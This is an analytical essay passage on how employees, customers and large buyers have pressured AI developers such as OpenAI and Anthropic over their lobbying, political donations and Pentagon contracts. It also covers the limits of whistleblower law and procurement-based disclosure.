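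OpenAI's staff had more success in 2026, though they did not win the same thing each time.

| What staff objected to | What followed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' opposition to SB 1047 (2024) | The companies kept opposing it | Nothing |
| OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future (May 2026) | OpenAI published a post distancing itself | A statement |
| Its support for an Illinois bill limiting liability (spring 2026) | It dropped that bill and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315 | A policy position |
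| The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future (2026) | They did not give a promised second $25 million | Personal spending |

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, about the super PAC Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that no outside political group spoke for the company and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It also said that OpenAI had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate.

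The post did not mention that Lehane had advised on how to set up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's non-profit arm, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been treating Brockman and OpenAI as the same thing, which is the confusion the employees were complaining about.

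The statement did have some use. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that staff could now show it to congressional aides. A legislator who fears Leading the Future's money may fear it a little less after reading that OpenAI doesn't stand behind the group. But the statement didn't require OpenAI to change its position on any bill.

In Illinois, OpenAI went further, giving up a bill that would have protected it from lawsuits and backing one that imposed duties on it. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states. An OpenAI spokesperson said internal debate was healthy but that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" was the technology and how fast it was advancing. People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives now expect some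 regulation and would rather shape it than fight it.

All three explanations could be partly true. OpenAI changed its position within weeks of staff complaining, so their pressure probably mattered, but the company had other reasons to change, and nobody outside it can tell how much each one mattered. OpenAI also backed a California auditing bill at the last minute. Late support counts for less than early support, because by then a company may only be backing a bill that already looks likely to pass.

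The effect of employee pressure on Brockman's donation is easy to overstate. He sent his message to staff in June, though it became public only at the end of September. But Stan reports that Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, so it was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May. They may have turned a delay into a refusal. The network kept the first $25 million and still had plenty of money from other donors.

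Some employees now apply pressure through political donations. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules. One researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. By the end of June the group had raised about $742,000, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million, roughly 100 times as much. The employees can't match that spending, but their support lets a candidate say that people who build the technology favor rules that its rich investors oppose. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's workers sided with Anthropic, their company's closest competitor, in their donations.

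Most protest at Anthropic has concerned safety or government work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Researchers also made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. More than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". These protests may influence what the companies ask of Congress, but their effect on any particular bill is hard to trace.

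Staff pressure may weaken a developer's political influence. Policymakers complained to Curi that the developers kept changing their minds, and a source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. If the source close to the administration is right, employees who win a change of position may leave their employer less able to pursue it.

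### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic says its employees' Class E shares carry a vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". The most important one seems to be that employees can help the founders overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Class E holders can't vote on a proposal about lobbying because it would go to a general vote, in which only the founders' Class F share and the Class A shares carry votes. An employee who also owns Class A shares can vote them, but has no more say than any other investor with the same number.

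Class E could still matter indirectly. Suppose the trust appointed directors who wanted Anthropic to support a strict law, and the founders tried to weaken the trust in response. If the founders needed the employees' votes to do this, the employees could refuse, or ask for a public account of the company's lobbying in return. The employees would have to be organised enough to bargain, and willing to oppose founders whom many of them joined the company to work for.

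### Why whistleblower laws rarely cover lobbying

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and they responded to the allegations in a public letter, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful about what they disclose and to whom.

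California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The developer may not punish them for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

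Almost every limit in SB 53's whistleblower protections applies to an employee who wants to expose lobbying. Lobbying against a safety bill is legal, so there is no violation to report. It also creates no specific danger by itself; at most, it stops legislators from reducing one. The employees who know most about a company's lobbying are on its policy and legal teams, but the law mostly protects safety staff. It protects reports to officials, but not leaks to journalists.

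The leak of Anthropic's draft bill changed the company's lobbying more than any formal remedy has. If the leaker was an Anthropic employee rather than someone in Congress, SB 53 would not have protected them.

Other laws give employees some protection. California protects employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking, such as bribery or a false lobbying report, to the government. It also limits employers' control over their workers' political activity, so OpenAI could not lawfully fire Cerón Uribe for his donations. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies, which have included SpaceX since June 2026 and Anthropic since 19 November, if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. A policy employee could use this protection if the company had lied to investors about its lobbying, but not if it had said nothing about it.

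Legislators could extend whistleblower protections to employees who tell a legislative committee that their company's lobbyists gave the committee false information about a model's risks. This would protect employees who give truthful evidence about safety without making every internal policy memo public.

### Boycotts

Customers are less organised than employees but far more numerous. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because the Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in one day, while Claude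 reached the top of Apple's download chart.

That means almost four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but the figure doesn't separate paying subscribers from free users. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month had left for good, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year, which is noticeable but small for a company of its size.

Within days OpenAI added stricter language on domestic surveillance to the contract, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked rushed. Customers had helped to change the contract, though employees and the press were objecting at the same time. There is no sign that the boycott changed OpenAI's lobbying. The Pentagon deal was easy to understand, and a rival with a similar product had just turned one down. A company's position on who certifies auditors is much harder to explain to most ChatGPT users.

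Boycotts over politics have a mixed record elsewhere. After the head of Goya, an American food company, praised Trump in 2020, people who opposed the resulting boycott bought more of its products. Three marketing researchers found that sales rose by 22 per cent, though the effect disappeared within three weeks. Tesla lost sales for much longer. Four economists at Yale estimated that Elon Musk's political activity reduced its US sales by between 1 million and 1.26 million vehicles from October 2022 to April 2025. Musk said in May 2025 that he would spend a lot less on politics, then gave millions more to Republican super PACs the next month.

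Musk controls SpaceX as well as Tesla, so Tesla's experience is a useful warning for anyone planning to boycott xAI. Customers imposed an enormous cost on Tesla, but the only result was a changed statement.

### Large buyers and what they could ask

A bank or hospital group that buys AI for thousands of staff can put conditions in its contract, just as many companies already require suppliers to report their emissions. It could ask the developer to list the AI bills it lobbied on in the past year, the side it took and any text it proposed. A private buyer can do this without anyone's permission. Answering wouldn't lose the developer any sales, so even a small customer might get a reply.

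Getting the developer to change its position would be harder. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. A customer that spends $100 million a year provides about 0.15 per cent of that. Dozens of large customers would have to act together, and some of them lobby on AI themselves and might not want disclosure of such lobbying to become customary.

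Governments have influence as customers beyond what they spend. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, which suggests they valued government users for more than the immediate income. Under the Byrd Amendment, a 1989 law, federal contractors must already certify that they did not use federal money to lobby for a contract, and report certain lobbyists they paid from other funds to help win it. The rule does not cover lobbying on AI legislation.

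In 2011, President Obama's staff drafted an order that would have made bidders for federal contracts disclose their political donations. Opponents said officials would use the information to punish companies that had backed the other party, and Congress barred agencies from requiring it. The ban concerns election spending, so a contract term that required companies to disclose only their lobbying might be allowed, but one that covered donations like Brockman's probably would not.

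The Constitution gives a government more room to require disclosure than to reward an opinion. The Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law in 1954. In 1996 it held that a government generally can't end a contract because the contractor criticised it, and in 2013 that Congress couldn't make groups adopt a policy view as a condition of receiving funds to fight AIDS. A state could therefore probably ask every AI supplier what it had lobbied for, but could not refuse to buy from those that had opposed a safety bill. State purchasing rules face a further risk, because courts have struck down some that regulated conduct already governed by federal law.

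The old fear of retaliation also looks more reasonable after 2026. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation. The ruling came only after about six months, and a smaller supplier might have given in before then.

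A government could reduce the danger by asking for the lobbying record only after choosing the supplier, and by publishing the answers. Officials could not then use the answers to choose the supplier, though they might still remember them when the contract came up for renewal.
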